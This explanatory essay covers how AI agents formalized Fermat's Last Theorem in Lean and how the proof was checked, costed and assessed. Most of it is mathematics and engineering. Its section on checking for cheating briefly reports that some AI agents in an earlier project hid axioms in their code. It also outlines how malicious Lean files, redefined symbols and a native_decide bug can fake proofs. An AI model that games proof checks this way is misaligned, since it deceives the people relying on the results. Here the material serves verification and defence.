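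The curve from Day 2, y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, is a small example, because an elliptic curve is its own Jacobian. Modulo 3, −9x and −15 vanish and the equation becomes y² + y = x³ + x². The points (5, 9) and (5, −10) become (2, 0) and (2, 2), which are still different. Mazur's argument relies on similar comparisons in much larger Jacobians.

Ribet's level lowering needs the same construction. Since agents can't put off definitions as they can proofs, a late definition delays everything built on it. Suppose the definition takes two days and the work that depends on it takes eight more. Agents who start the definition on Day 1 finish on Day 10, but if they spend the first three days on other useful work, they finish on Day 13. An instruction to treat the Jacobian as urgent could shorten the whole run.

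The instruction to finish Mazur's theorem soon is different, because other cards could import the theorem before it had a proof. Finishing it early would not by itself make the project end sooner, and level lowering and modularity lifting stayed open for six days after Mazur's theorem closed. But the proof seriously tests the shared definitions, so finishing it early could reveal an unusable one on Day 5 instead of Day 11. Later work can also reuse the lemmas.

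The agents' comments on the evening of Day 5 show that they concentrated on Mazur's theorem that day. They may have been following Peng's instruction, or they may have chosen the target themselves, as their shared plan already contained an estimate for it that morning. It is impossible to tell which without knowing when Peng gave the instruction.

### The reviewer's remark

In the remark behind the Day 6 passage, the reviewer commented on the mathematics rather than priorities, pointing out that the proof did not follow Mazur's 1978 paper. That paper's argument depends on a formal immersion, roughly a map that sends distinct points near a cusp of the modular curve to distinct points. The agent agreed after finding that the finished proof did not need such a map.

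The theorem had been proved about five hours earlier, so the remark changed only how the agent described the proof. But it shows that at least one person was reading the mathematics closely during the run. Anthropic's statement that people wrote no mathematics must therefore mean that they wrote no statements or proofs, not that they made no mathematical comments. Anthropic doesn't name the reviewer, quote the remark, or say whether the reviewer commented on anything that was still open.

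### What the agents started with

The largest human contribution was the proof itself, which Wiles, Taylor, Ribet, Mazur and others had found long before the run, and which Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had written up in one place. The agents drew on this literature constantly, often from memory.

On the evening of Day 5, for instance, an agent recalled that the Taylor–Wiles argument has a famous difficulty at the prime 5, but not how the original papers deal with it. From what it remembered of three of those papers, it reconstructed the known argument for why the difficulty does no harm and checked that it applied. In the main case, trouble would arise only if a certain group had a quotient that is cyclic of order 4. The group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and its largest commutative quotient has two elements, so it has no such quotient.

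People had also written a good deal of the Lean that the proof uses. Besides using Mathlib, the agents adapted 106 files from the Imperial College project and from flt-regular, the earlier Lean proof for regular primes. These files are more important than their share of the finished proof suggests, which is less than 0.2% of its 60,474 files.

The work on regular primes supplies cases that the main argument does not reach. It goes back to Ernst Kummer, who in the nineteenth century used a complex number ζ with ζᵖ = 1 to split the left side of Fermat's equation into p factors:

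aᵖ + bᵖ = (a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) … (a + ζᵖ⁻¹b)

If numbers of this kind had unique prime factorizations, as whole numbers do, one could compare the factors with cᵖ and reach a contradiction. Often they don't, but the argument can still be made to work for regular primes. The hardest step is Kummer's lemma, which gives a condition for some of these numbers to be pth powers. In *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, Best, Birkbeck and colleagues proved the lemma using a series of older theorems by David Hilbert, which were easier to formalize than the modern proof. If the agents' own argument starts at 17, as Xena reports, then the proof for exponents 5, 7, 11 and 13 depends on that earlier work by six people.

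The agents took more than the opening steps from the Imperial project. In an assessment after the run, included in Anthropic's timeline, Claude noted that the code for deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching was partly adapted from Imperial's files. Both belong to modularity lifting, so some human-written Lean went into one of the deepest parts of the proof.

For the opening reduction, the agents could follow a plan that experts had already adapted for formalization. According to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Taylor planned the route partly around Buzzard's advice about which steps would be simple to formalize and which would cause trouble.

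### "Direction from a researcher"

Anthropic described the run differently in November, two months after the announcement. Martin, Peng and three others wrote that the work had relied on Prove2Me and "direction from a researcher", and that it "took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days".

The two descriptions are compatible, since a researcher can direct a project with a handful of short messages, but they give quite different impressions of how much the researcher steered the first run. Each suits the post it appears in. The September post announced what Claude could do, while the November post described a new run without a researcher's steering, which looks more impressive if the first run had a good deal of steering.

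There is a strong case for calling the August run autonomous. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems. Reading the statements at one minute each would have taken a person 505 hours, nearly twice as long as the run lasted, so people could not have supervised most of this work. The published excerpts show agents finding and replacing false statements and abandoning failed routes, often in the middle of the night.

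Other projects have used the word "supervision" for much closer involvement. In a September 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Auguste Poiroux described how people supervised a formalization by Gauss, an agent from the company Math Inc. They revised the written statements and proofs Gauss was working from when it struggled, and they checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that anyone did this for the Fermat agents.

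One argument for calling the run directed is that even a short message from a person can have a large effect. A sentence about the Jacobian takes a few seconds to write and can change what dozens of agents do for days. People also made the decision that seems to have mattered most, to move to Prove2Me after the first attempts had failed. Anthropic writes that "we switched", and nothing in its account suggests that the agents proposed the move.

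Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks separately who did the mathematics, who chose the order of work and who designed the organisation.

**The mathematics.** Mathematicians supplied the main ideas, and the agents did nearly all of the formalization. They had to decide how to define each object, how to divide a theorem, and what to do when the library lacked a textbook fact. The agents therefore did more in the Fermat run than "the mechanical labor" beneath human decisions, which is how Chen and colleagues describe their usual share on Prove2Me. On Day 10, for example, an agent replaced a statement that needed serious analysis with an algebraic one it devised.

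Both the agents and Peng influenced the order of work, but it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The agents chose open statements from the graph from hour to hour, while Peng could move a whole topic to the front. If he did this only twice in eleven days, the agents effectively ran their own schedule, but if he did it every few hours, he was closer to a project manager.

A log of the human messages would settle this, but Anthropic has not published one, or even the number of messages. With a log, one could compare the times of the messages with the submission times on Prove2Me. A jump in new cards about Jacobians in the hours after the first instruction would be good evidence that the instruction worked. If the number of new cards was already rising, Peng may only have endorsed what the agents were doing.

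Even that would not show how the run would have gone without him. The November repeat succeeded without a directing researcher, but its agents used a newer model and had 47 lemmas already proved in the August run.

People designed almost all of the project's organisation and built the platform and the harness. DAPLab, the lab behind Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the proof possible. The agents organised themselves within this setup, for example by handing over tasks and reviewing each other's statements, although they may have been instructed to do some of this.

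It is unclear whether a person or the agents chose the large theorems that divided the work. On an ordinary Prove2Me mission, the captain chooses the milestones and has to confirm each core statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens. The Fermat run had a one-line goal, so people had far less to check, but someone still had to divide the proof. Anthropic's announcement includes a chart of milestones from "the Prove2Me plan that Claude used", grouped under three core theorems, but does not name the plan's author. If Peng wrote the plan, a person made the first and broadest division of the proof. If the agents wrote it, they took over a task that Chen and colleagues, Peng among them, still describe as a matter of human judgement.

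## From a mark on the platform to a checked proof, 18 August to September 2026

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the night of 17 August, Lean had not yet checked the proof as a whole. The platform had compiled each card's proof separately, against the bare statements of its children, which end in `sorry`. Under Property 1, the rule that a theorem is verified once the lemmas it relies on are verified, these pieces form a complete proof if the platform's records are right and the graph contains no circular dependencies.

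### Two cards in a circle

Suppose one card states that 7 is even and another states that 9 is even. One agent proves the first from the second by subtracting 2, and another proves the second from the first by adding 2. Both arguments are valid because adding or subtracting 2 keeps an even number even. Each file compiles against the other card's statement, has the right type and contains no `sorry` of its own, but both statements are false.

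The circle is visible only in the graph. Nobody could find it by checking the cards one at a time, because neither file contains a mistake.

Prove2Me should leave both of these cards open forever, since it closes a card only after closing its children, and each card depends on the other. But a circle can also arise when someone copies proofs out of the platform. Suppose theorem A has two accepted proofs, a complete one and a proof-sketch that relies on B, and B's only proof relies on A. The platform would correctly mark both theorems as proved. But anyone who exported B's proof with the proof-sketch for A, instead of the complete proof, would have proved neither theorem, because the two files rely on each other even though each compiles separately.

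An unproved end is a simpler fault. The proof for 7 would also compile if the card for 9 had no proof at all.

One simple procedure finds both faults. It removes every card that has a proof and no remaining children, and repeats this until it can remove no more. Cards in a circle and cards without a proof remain, along with any cards that depend on them. If the procedure removes the root, every card beneath it has a proof.

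The procedure works only if the list of dependencies is complete. If the proof for 9 used the card for 7 without declaring it, the graph would show one link instead of two, and the circle would not appear.

### "Pending the independent re-check"

The agents treated the mark as provisional. At 10:02 pm, one of them called the moment historic but added "modulo re-check". At 10:25 pm, a person asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent decided to reply in at most six lines, without jargon, and to include a precise caveat "to prevent over-claiming to colleagues".

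Anthropic also published a longer update that an agent wrote in the same minute. The agent explained that each of the roughly 30,000 cards had a machine-checked proof "against its children's statements", and that the agents had not assumed any of the large theorems as axioms. But the platform checked cards one at a time. The agent wrote that, until the whole tree had passed a separate check, the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" rather than "FLT is formalized".

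The agent expected a first result between 9 and 10 the next morning, followed by a replay through the kernel. It allowed about a week to join the cards into a single Lean project. The recheck was "independent" of the platform but not of Anthropic, whose own team ran it.

### From 29,511 cards to one project

On the morning of 18 August, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards in the final proof from source, outside Prove2Me. This could expose a damaged file, a wrong entry in the platform's database, or a proof that the server had accepted by mistake.

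According to the agent's plan, the recheck would also match each proof's type to its card, check the graph for cycles and unproved leaves, and limit each proof's axioms to Lean's standard three plus the card's declared children. The axiom limit is meant to catch undeclared dependencies. On the platform, every imported statement ends in `sorry`, and Lean's axiom list shows the same `sorry` entry whichever statement it came from. If each child is instead a separate named axiom, a proof that uses an undeclared card has an extra name in its list.

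The next day, the team built the whole tree as a single Lean project. Lean does not build files that import each other in a circle, so the build was a second test for circles. It could also expose pieces that had compiled separately but did not fit together, for example because a lemma and the theorem above it used different definitions of a modular curve. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms, so any `sorry` in the proof would have made it fail.

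Joining the files takes more than copying them into one folder, because the names in them can clash. Chen and colleagues explain that an agent on Prove2Me submits every proof as a theorem named `solution`. Lean does not allow two theorems with the same full name in one project, and the names of helper lemmas can clash too. Resolving these clashes was probably part of the "de-duplication work" for which the agent had allowed a week. The team had a working build within two days, so this estimate was too high as well.

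The same build derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. The agents' version requires a, b and c to be greater than 0, while Mathlib's requires them to be nonzero, which is equivalent for natural numbers. This step would have failed if the agents' version had covered less, such as only the exponents up to 1,000.

### Comparator

A successful build does not rule out cheating. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious program can get a theorem into the project without a proper check by the kernel. A file can also redefine a symbol so that a trivial statement looks like a famous one. This is a realistic concern with AI agents, since some workers in the project on 26 textbooks hid axioms deep in their code.

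The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, wrote a tool called comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The user supplies a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a solution file from the party that claims to have proved it. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works through these steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which restricts what programs inside them can do to the rest of the computer.
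2. It exports the definitions, theorems and proofs from both.
3. It checks that everything the statement refers to is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the whole exported solution through Lean's kernel again.

Step 3 detects redefined symbols. Suppose a file changed the meaning of `^` so that `a ^ n` was always 1. The line `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` would look right, but it would mean only that 1 + 1 is not 1. Comparator would detect the change because it compares the definitions behind the symbols as well as the statement.

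Step 5 exposes a theorem that got into the project without a valid proof. The kernel checks the exported proofs from scratch, regardless of what the compiled files recorded as already checked.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and the proof passed every step. A reader who wants to know what the agents proved can therefore read that short file and the Mathlib definitions it uses, and ignore the other 13 million lines. According to Lean, the guarantee still assumes a sound sandbox and a correct kernel.

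### A second kernel

In the check Anthropic describes, comparator replayed the proof through Lean's own kernel, although Anthropic lists comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers. Because nanoda is a separate kernel, written in Rust, it can expose a bug in Lean's kernel that the build and the replay would both miss.

nanoda accepted every declaration, including the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. The team had modified it slightly to make it faster. It published the changes, which leave the rules for checking proofs as they were, so outsiders can inspect them.

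Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs that summer. Version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed one that a malicious program could use only while running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator (Lean, 2026). Version 4.32.2, released six days later, fixed a bug that worked even against comparator (Lean, 2026). nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed. Version 4.33.0 fixed further bugs, and Lean's developers warn that some of them also get past comparator unless the user adds a checker such as nanoda.

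Four days after the Fermat run ended, Lean (2026) released version 4.33.1 with more fixes. One fixed a bug in how the kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched x with y and y with z, it treated x and z as equal too. This is sound in ordinary mathematics, but the kernel's test is incomplete and can fail to match x with z directly, so its result depended on earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use this to prove a contradiction, and nanoda rejected both.

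nanoda did not catch every false proof. Another bug fixed in 4.33.1 was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. In some cases where the kernel should have rejected an expression as malformed, it merely concluded that the expression was not a proposition and carried on. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, does not have this bug.

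Agreement between two kernels is therefore strong evidence but not a guarantee. The exploits were built deliberately, and a formalization is very unlikely to contain one by accident. The remaining worry is that an agent might have built one on purpose.

### Buzzard's check

Kevin Buzzard was at a music festival in Wales when he received Anthropic's email. He took the sender for a crank and, according to Xena, learned the news only about a week later, when he went through his unread messages. He then compiled the code, ran comparator on it, and reported that "it checks out". In a statement for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, he said that the proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

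An outside expert whose own project had the same goal ran this check, but he used a large machine that Anthropic had given him access to. The code is public, so anyone with similar hardware can repeat the check.

Buzzard also looked for cheating, according to The Next Web. He asked an AI agent to find every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, and he inspected them. They defined a convenience tactic, a shortcut for writing proofs. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code was plainly developing the mathematics the proof needs.

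His search made sense because both July exploits described above start from a malicious program in a Lean file. But it relied on an agent to sort millions of lines correctly, and someone could disguise part of an exploit as an ordinary definition.

The course of the run also makes cheating unlikely. An agent that could prove a contradiction could have closed any card in a few lines, including the root on the first day. Instead the agents spent eleven days on number theory, and false statements repeatedly held them up. This doesn't rule out an exploit on one difficult card, so it matters that two kernels checked every declaration.

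### A proof that fits the margin

On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 seemed to accept. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Lean can work out what such an operation returns by following its logical definition, or by compiling it into machine code and running that, which is faster. The command `native_decide` uses the second way to settle a yes-or-no question and accepts the answer as true.

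The two ways should always agree, but here they did not. The fake proof extracts a one-byte piece of the text "a truly marvelous proof", starting at an extremely large position. The logical definition gives an empty result, because the text ends long before that position, but the compiled code returns the whole text. Lean can therefore prove that the same piece of text is both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it can prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

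The bug is not in the kernel. Whenever a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean records the compiled program's answer as an additional axiom. For the fake proof, `#print axioms` lists four:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
 flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

The first three are the standard ones, and the fourth reveals the trick.

The Fermat agents' proof therefore can't depend on this bug. Anthropic's single build and comparator both reject any axiom beyond the standard three, and would have done so in August, before anyone outside knew about the bug. A second kernel doesn't provide this protection, because a kernel checks what follows from the axioms, and if it accepts the fourth axiom, the rest of the fake proof is valid.

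All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 have the bug. The developers merged a fix for part of it about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it and fixed the rest within five days. The complete fix is in the first release candidate of version 4.34.

No one has publicly reported rechecking the Fermat repository on Lean 4.34 or later. A recheck would add little for the text bug, because the list of axioms already rules it out. The kernel bugs fixed in 4.33.1 are a better reason to do one. Anthropic's account mentions a move from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 but does not specify whether this means 4.33.0, which still had those bugs, or 4.33.1, or which version each check used.

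According to The Next Web, Buzzard said that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problems in the version used. That would fit 4.33.1 better than 4.33.0, since OpenAI's models had helped to find the problems in 4.33.0. If the checks used an older version, nanoda's approval still protects the proof against the two exploits of the equality bug, but not against the exploit that both kernels accepted. Someone could close this gap by exporting the proof again and running it through a checker without the bug behind that exploit, which should not require any repairs to the agents' files.

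## What the run consumed and the kind of proof it left

The successful run used about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic. That averages about 6,300 tokens a second over the run's eleven days. It also averages about 200,000 tokens for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof, or about 460 for each of its 13 million lines.

Writing a line of Lean takes far fewer tokens than that. If a line averages 30 tokens, which is only a guess, the 10.5 million lines outside the generated boilerplate would take about 315 million tokens, or 5% of the total. The rest went into reasoning, rejected proofs, reviews, searches and messages. For example, the agent that worked out why the prime 5 causes no problem in the Taylor–Wiles argument wrote several hundred words of prose on the question.

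### An estimate of the price

Anthropic has not published what the run cost, and the internal model had no list price. The roughly comparable Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its release on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At those prices, the output of the Fermat run would have cost about $300,000, or $10 per theorem. At the next model's lower price of $40 per million, given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it would have cost $240,000.

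These estimates leave out input tokens, which may have cost more than the output. Each time an agent takes a step, the model needs the agent's whole context again, so the input can easily be a hundred times as long as the output. Assuming that ratio, the run had 600 billion input tokens, which would cost $4.8 million at the full price of Fable 5.2. But the model has usually processed most of this text before, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it can reuse. If all the input were charged at that price, it would cost $120,000. For the combinatorics textbook, a similar discount reduced the estimated cost by more than three quarters.

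The estimates also omit the failed attempts, the computers that compiled the proofs and the salaries of the people involved. But a company may pay much less than its own list price to run a model.

Buzzard wondered on the Xena blog whether Anthropic had spent more than his five-year, £1 million grant. The output tokens alone would have cost less than a third of that amount, but with input tokens included, the total could be above or below it. The grant also pays for work that the agents did not attempt.

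### Thirteen million lines

The finished proof consists of 60,474 files. Besides the 29,511 theorems, they contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas, each local to one proof file. Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich (2026) compared the files with Mathlib's the day after the announcement, and Claude made further comparisons in the assessment that Anthropic published with the proof:

| | Fermat proof | Mathlib |
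|---|---|---|
| Lines | about 13 million | about 2.2 million |
| Files | 60,474 | over 8,000 |
| Median length of a file | 63 lines | 186 lines |
| Files longer than 1,500 lines | over 900 | 2 |

The median file is short because Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs apart. If each theorem has one file for its statement and another for its proof, these make up 59,022 of the files, leaving about 1,450 for definitions, adapted code and everything else. Nearly half the files would contain little more than a statement. Some proofs are very long, which raises the average to about 215 lines, more than three times the median.

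Published counts of the same proof differ slightly. Anthropic's announcement rounds the number of theorems to 29,500, and its figure of 30,300 includes theorems that the final proof does not use. Anthropic gives the length as about 13 million lines, Buzzard as over 13.4 million and Claude as 13.5 million, apparently because they rounded the same number differently. Rounding also explains why the proof is "over 5x" the size of Mathlib in the announcement and six times in Claude's assessment. Ullrich counted 60,475 files, one more than Claude, perhaps because only Ullrich included a top-level file.

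A complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard found that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The proof has only about six times as many lines, so its average line takes more than three times as long to compile. The ratio of build times depends on the hardware and versions used. In April, Ullrich reported in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (2026) that Mathlib could be built in nine and a half minutes on another machine. By that figure, the Fermat build takes 37 times as long.

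The build is slow partly because many proofs make Lean search a great deal. Lean normally stops a computation that exceeds a limit, measured in units called heartbeats. The Fermat project's general limit is 20 times Lean's default, and about 11,700 files set their own limits. Some of these go up to 2,000 times the default, and others remove the limit entirely. Mathlib has five such settings, each for a single definition or theorem. Once the platform had accepted a slow proof, an agent trying to close a card had little reason to look for a faster one.

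### The same lemma in 300 files

Much of the code is duplicated. According to Claude's assessment, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in at least one other proof file. If this share applies to the 533,000 local lemmas, more than 200,000 of them are repeats. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

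Claude attributes the duplication to agents proving each card in isolation. An agent could put any lemma it needed into its own proof file. To share the lemma, it would have had to post a separate card with a plain-language description, and other agents would have had to find it. Prove2Me's search helps agents find cards, but a lemma inside another agent's proof has no card or description of its own.

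If 300 proofs need a ten-line lemma and each includes its own copy, the project contains 3,000 lines where ten would have been enough. But for each agent, copying the lemma is less trouble than writing a card and waiting for the platform to accept it, and most of the benefit of a shared card would go to the other 299 proofs.

The share of repeated statements is about twice the share of copied lines. The repeated lemmas may be shorter than average, or agents may often have proved the same statement in different ways. The published figures are not enough to tell which. The second explanation would mean more wasted work, because copying a finished proof takes few tokens and finding a new one may take many.

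Copying added little to the run's output. Even if agents wrote out every copied line token by token, a fifth of 13.5 million lines at 30 tokens each would come to about 81 million tokens, or 1.4% of the total. The copies matter more to people who have to compile, read or update the proof.

### Keeping old proofs working

Generated preambles make up 31% of the project's bytes. They are blocks of settings at the start of a file that limit what Lean can use automatically in the proof.

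They are needed because the same proof can succeed in one setting and fail in another. Many Lean proofs use `simp`, a command that simplifies an expression with every available lemma that somebody has marked for this purpose. In this small example, `simp` removes the zero and the last line finishes the proof:

```
theorem drop_zero (x y : ℕ) (h : x = y) :
    x + 0 = y := by
  simp
  exact h
```

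After `simp`, it remains to prove x = y, which is exactly the assumption h. If another file adds a `simp` lemma that rewrites this equation in a different form, the last line may no longer fit, in which case Lean rejects the proof even though the theorem is still true. Instances, which are facts that Lean looks up by itself, such as that the integers form a ring, cause similar trouble. Adding an instance can lead Lean to choose a different one than before.

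In a project with 60,000 files, a proof may import many lemmas and instances that its author never saw. The preambles switch off those that could interfere. This keeps the proofs stable but adds a lot of text. The boilerplate makes up only about 19% of the lines, so if it consists mostly of preambles, its lines are nearly twice as long as the others.

The preambles did not protect the proofs from changes to Lean itself. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) had to change. Of these, 5,672 (19% of all proof files) needed individual repair, and the other 1,948 presumably needed only automated bulk edits.

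Duplication makes such repairs harder. If a new version of Lean breaks the proof of a shared lemma, someone can repair it once, but if 300 files have their own copies, every copy needs the repair. A program can apply the same correction to exact copies, but this is harder to do for 300 different proofs of the same statement.

The separation into cards also helps here, because a broken proof leaves the statement on its card intact, and the proofs that rely on that statement can stay as they are. Agents can make thousands of repairs at the same time, and each agent needs to understand only the file it is repairing. Anthropic has not reported how long the upgrade took or how many tokens it used.

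### Parallel work or shared code

The agents on the combinatorics textbook had the opposite problem because they worked in shared files. One agent's improvement could help all the others, but it had to wait in the merge queue and could conflict with their changes.

The Fermat agents avoided these conflicts by sharing little beyond definitions and the statements on cards. This suited the goal of proving one theorem quickly. Sharing matters more in a library that other people will use for years, because a lemma is written once but compiled and read many times.

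Cleaning up after the proof is finished may make both possible. A program could find the exact copies, keep one of each in a common file and replace the others with imports. The kernel would reject any proof that the cleanup broke. Statements that express the same fact in different words would be harder to find, and someone would have to decide which version to keep.

Even the easy part of this cleanup would bring back some old difficulties. If thousands of proofs import one file of common lemmas, changing a statement in that file can affect all of them, and Lean may have to recompile them. Mathlib's maintainers accept this because a library exists to share lemmas. They also have people who decide where a lemma belongs and how general it should be. The November repeat of the Fermat project, which did not use Prove2Me, produced a shorter proof.

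### Why Mathlib would not accept it

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial College project and to explain what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude answered that the same kernel checks both, so they do not differ in correctness. It described its own work as a finished proof in almost entirely machine-written files, and Imperial's as an unfinished library that people could read, reuse and maintain. It added that its proof's enormous line count did not mean it contained "more mathematics" than Mathlib.

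Some of the obstacles Claude listed are matters of presentation. Mathlib requires an explanatory comment on every definition and major theorem, but the Fermat proof was published without comments. The team had removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Many lemmas have machine-made names, and some files and lines are longer than Mathlib allows. Xena reports that even moving from one file to another can be sluggish on a machine with 500 GB of memory. Anthropic gave Buzzard web pages that he found easier to explore.

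Mathlib's maintainers want each major theorem in a general form that many later proofs can use, but the agents proved special cases of the theorems of Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell. The project's own documentation includes a warning not to cite these results as the general classical theorems.

Some of the definitions also depend on the equation chosen for an elliptic curve. For example, y² = x³ + 64 and y² = x³ + 1 describe the same curve, because replacing x by 4x and y by 8y in the first and dividing by 64 gives the second. Mathematicians usually want properties of the curve that don't depend on this choice. Using one of these definitions for the curve itself therefore requires a proof that every suitable equation gives the same answer. The Fermat argument works with a specific curve, so it can avoid much of this work.

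People can also review only so much code. In mid-2026 Mathlib had over 2,600 open pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting for a decision. Splitting the 10.5 million non-boilerplate lines of the Fermat proof into 500-line pull requests would create 21,000 more, about eight times the existing backlog. Contributors must also disclose their use of language models and understand everything an AI has written for them, and nobody could honestly claim to understand the whole Fermat proof.

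Claude suggested that people use parts of the code as a reference for new contributions to Mathlib. It mentioned modular curves and their Jacobians, Galois representations, Hecke algebras (which organise the symmetries of modular forms) and several other subjects that Mathlib lacked. Contributors would still have to choose the right definitions and level of generality, but could look up a complete formal proof when a detail was unclear.

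Claude was assessing its own work, but most of its criticisms are based on counts that anyone can repeat using the public files. Its explanation for the duplication is harder to test, because it depends on what the agents knew and could find when they wrote each lemma.

### What the proof is worth

In *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the mathematician David H. Bailey wrote that the result had shocked the mathematical community. He placed it in a line of formalizations that includes the Kepler conjecture, which says that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. He noted that Lean is laborious to use even for highly trained researchers. Nature's *Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) called the proof a major milestone in mathematics.

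Buzzard was enthusiastic too, although he thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the proof. He values it for showing that AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult literature from beginning to end. He expects formalization to keep up with new research. He also hopes it will expose incomplete arguments in the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. Some papers there rely on results that are "known to the experts" but may not have a full published proof.

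In his statement for Anthropic, Buzzard also said that formalizations by AI are now robust enough to build on. The Fermat agents did build many layers of difficult theorems on one another, and the final result passed every check. Claude's description of the proof as fragile applies to its use as a library, which also has to keep working with new versions of Lean and serve people with other goals. The repairs and special cases are a serious weakness for that purpose.

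Both Buzzard and Anthropic hope that automatic formalization will make refereeing easier. After a prize of 100,000 marks for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs within a year. In 1993, several mathematicians checked Wiles's first proof intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed the gap in it. If authors had to submit a complete Lean proof of an agreed statement, a computer could reject every incorrect attempt, and a gap like Wiles's would remain visible as a `sorry`.

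Papers would still need referees to judge whether a result is new, interesting and clearly explained, and someone would still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. Anthropic expects formal proofs to become a common addition to papers but does not think they should replace explanations written for people. It argues that formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with mathematics produced by AI, which Buzzard says is currently very laborious for people to check.

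How much formalization would lighten this burden depends partly on how much each project can reuse. Buzzard estimates that the full argument for Fermat's Last Theorem takes up about 2,000 to 3,000 pages, so $300,000 for the output tokens comes to $100 to $150 a page. For the 129 pages by Wiles and Taylor alone, the price is over $2,300 a page, because the agents also had to formalize the results those pages cite.

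At the lower rate, the output for a 30-page paper would cost $3,000 to $4,500 if Lean already had everything the paper relies on. A paper that needs the general form of Ribet's theorem could not use the agents' version, so somebody would have to formalize the missing cases first.

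## Later runs, with and without the platform, September to November 2026

A formalization on Prove2Me can cost far less than hundreds of thousands of dollars. In September, Anthropic researchers reported a three-day project on Vinogradov's three primes theorem that needed only three personal subscriptions to Claude Max, a plan for heavy users. At the $200 a month that Chen and colleagues assume for a subscription, three cost $600 for a whole month.

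The proof uses the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which lends itself to shared work. The method counts the ways to write a number N as a sum of three primes with an integral:

r(N) = ∫₀¹ S(α)³ e^(−2πiNα) dα

Here S(α) is the sum of e^(2πipα) over all primes p up to N. Multiplying out the cube gives one term for every ordered triple of these primes. A triple that adds up to N contributes 1 to the integral, and every other triple contributes 0. For example, r(9) is 4, because 3 + 3 + 3 works in one order and 2 + 2 + 5 in three. The theorem is that r(N) is greater than 0 for every sufficiently large odd N.

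The standard proof then treats two ranges of α separately. S(α) is large near fractions with small denominators, such as 1/2 or 2/3, and theorems about primes in arithmetic progressions give its size there. This part of the integral grows roughly like N²/(log N)³ when N is odd. Everywhere else, an upper bound is enough to show that the rest of the integral cannot cancel the main part. Different agents can prove the two estimates at the same time, and a proof-sketch can combine them before either is finished.

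Anthropic concluded that people could formalize major results together on consumer subscriptions, given the right tools. However, it did not report a run of the same task without Prove2Me, so the experiment does not show how much the platform helped. The theorem is also far easier to prove than Fermat's Last Theorem and requires much less new machinery.

### How Axiom divided the "enormous theorem"

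In October, the company Axiom Math completed a larger project with a different system, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians call this result the enormous theorem because its proof is so long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

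A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Doing one after another gives a transformation that is also in the collection, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which belong to a few kinds of infinite family, apart from 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

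Much of the proof works by cases. Every noncyclic finite simple group contains an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. Mathematicians identify the group from the involution's centralizer, the set of all elements that commute with it. In the group of 60 rotations of an icosahedron, for instance, an involution is a half-turn, which commutes with exactly four rotations, including itself. No other noncyclic finite simple group has an involution whose centralizer is that size. Other centralizers lead to other groups, and separate teams can work on many of these cases using only the statements of each other's results.

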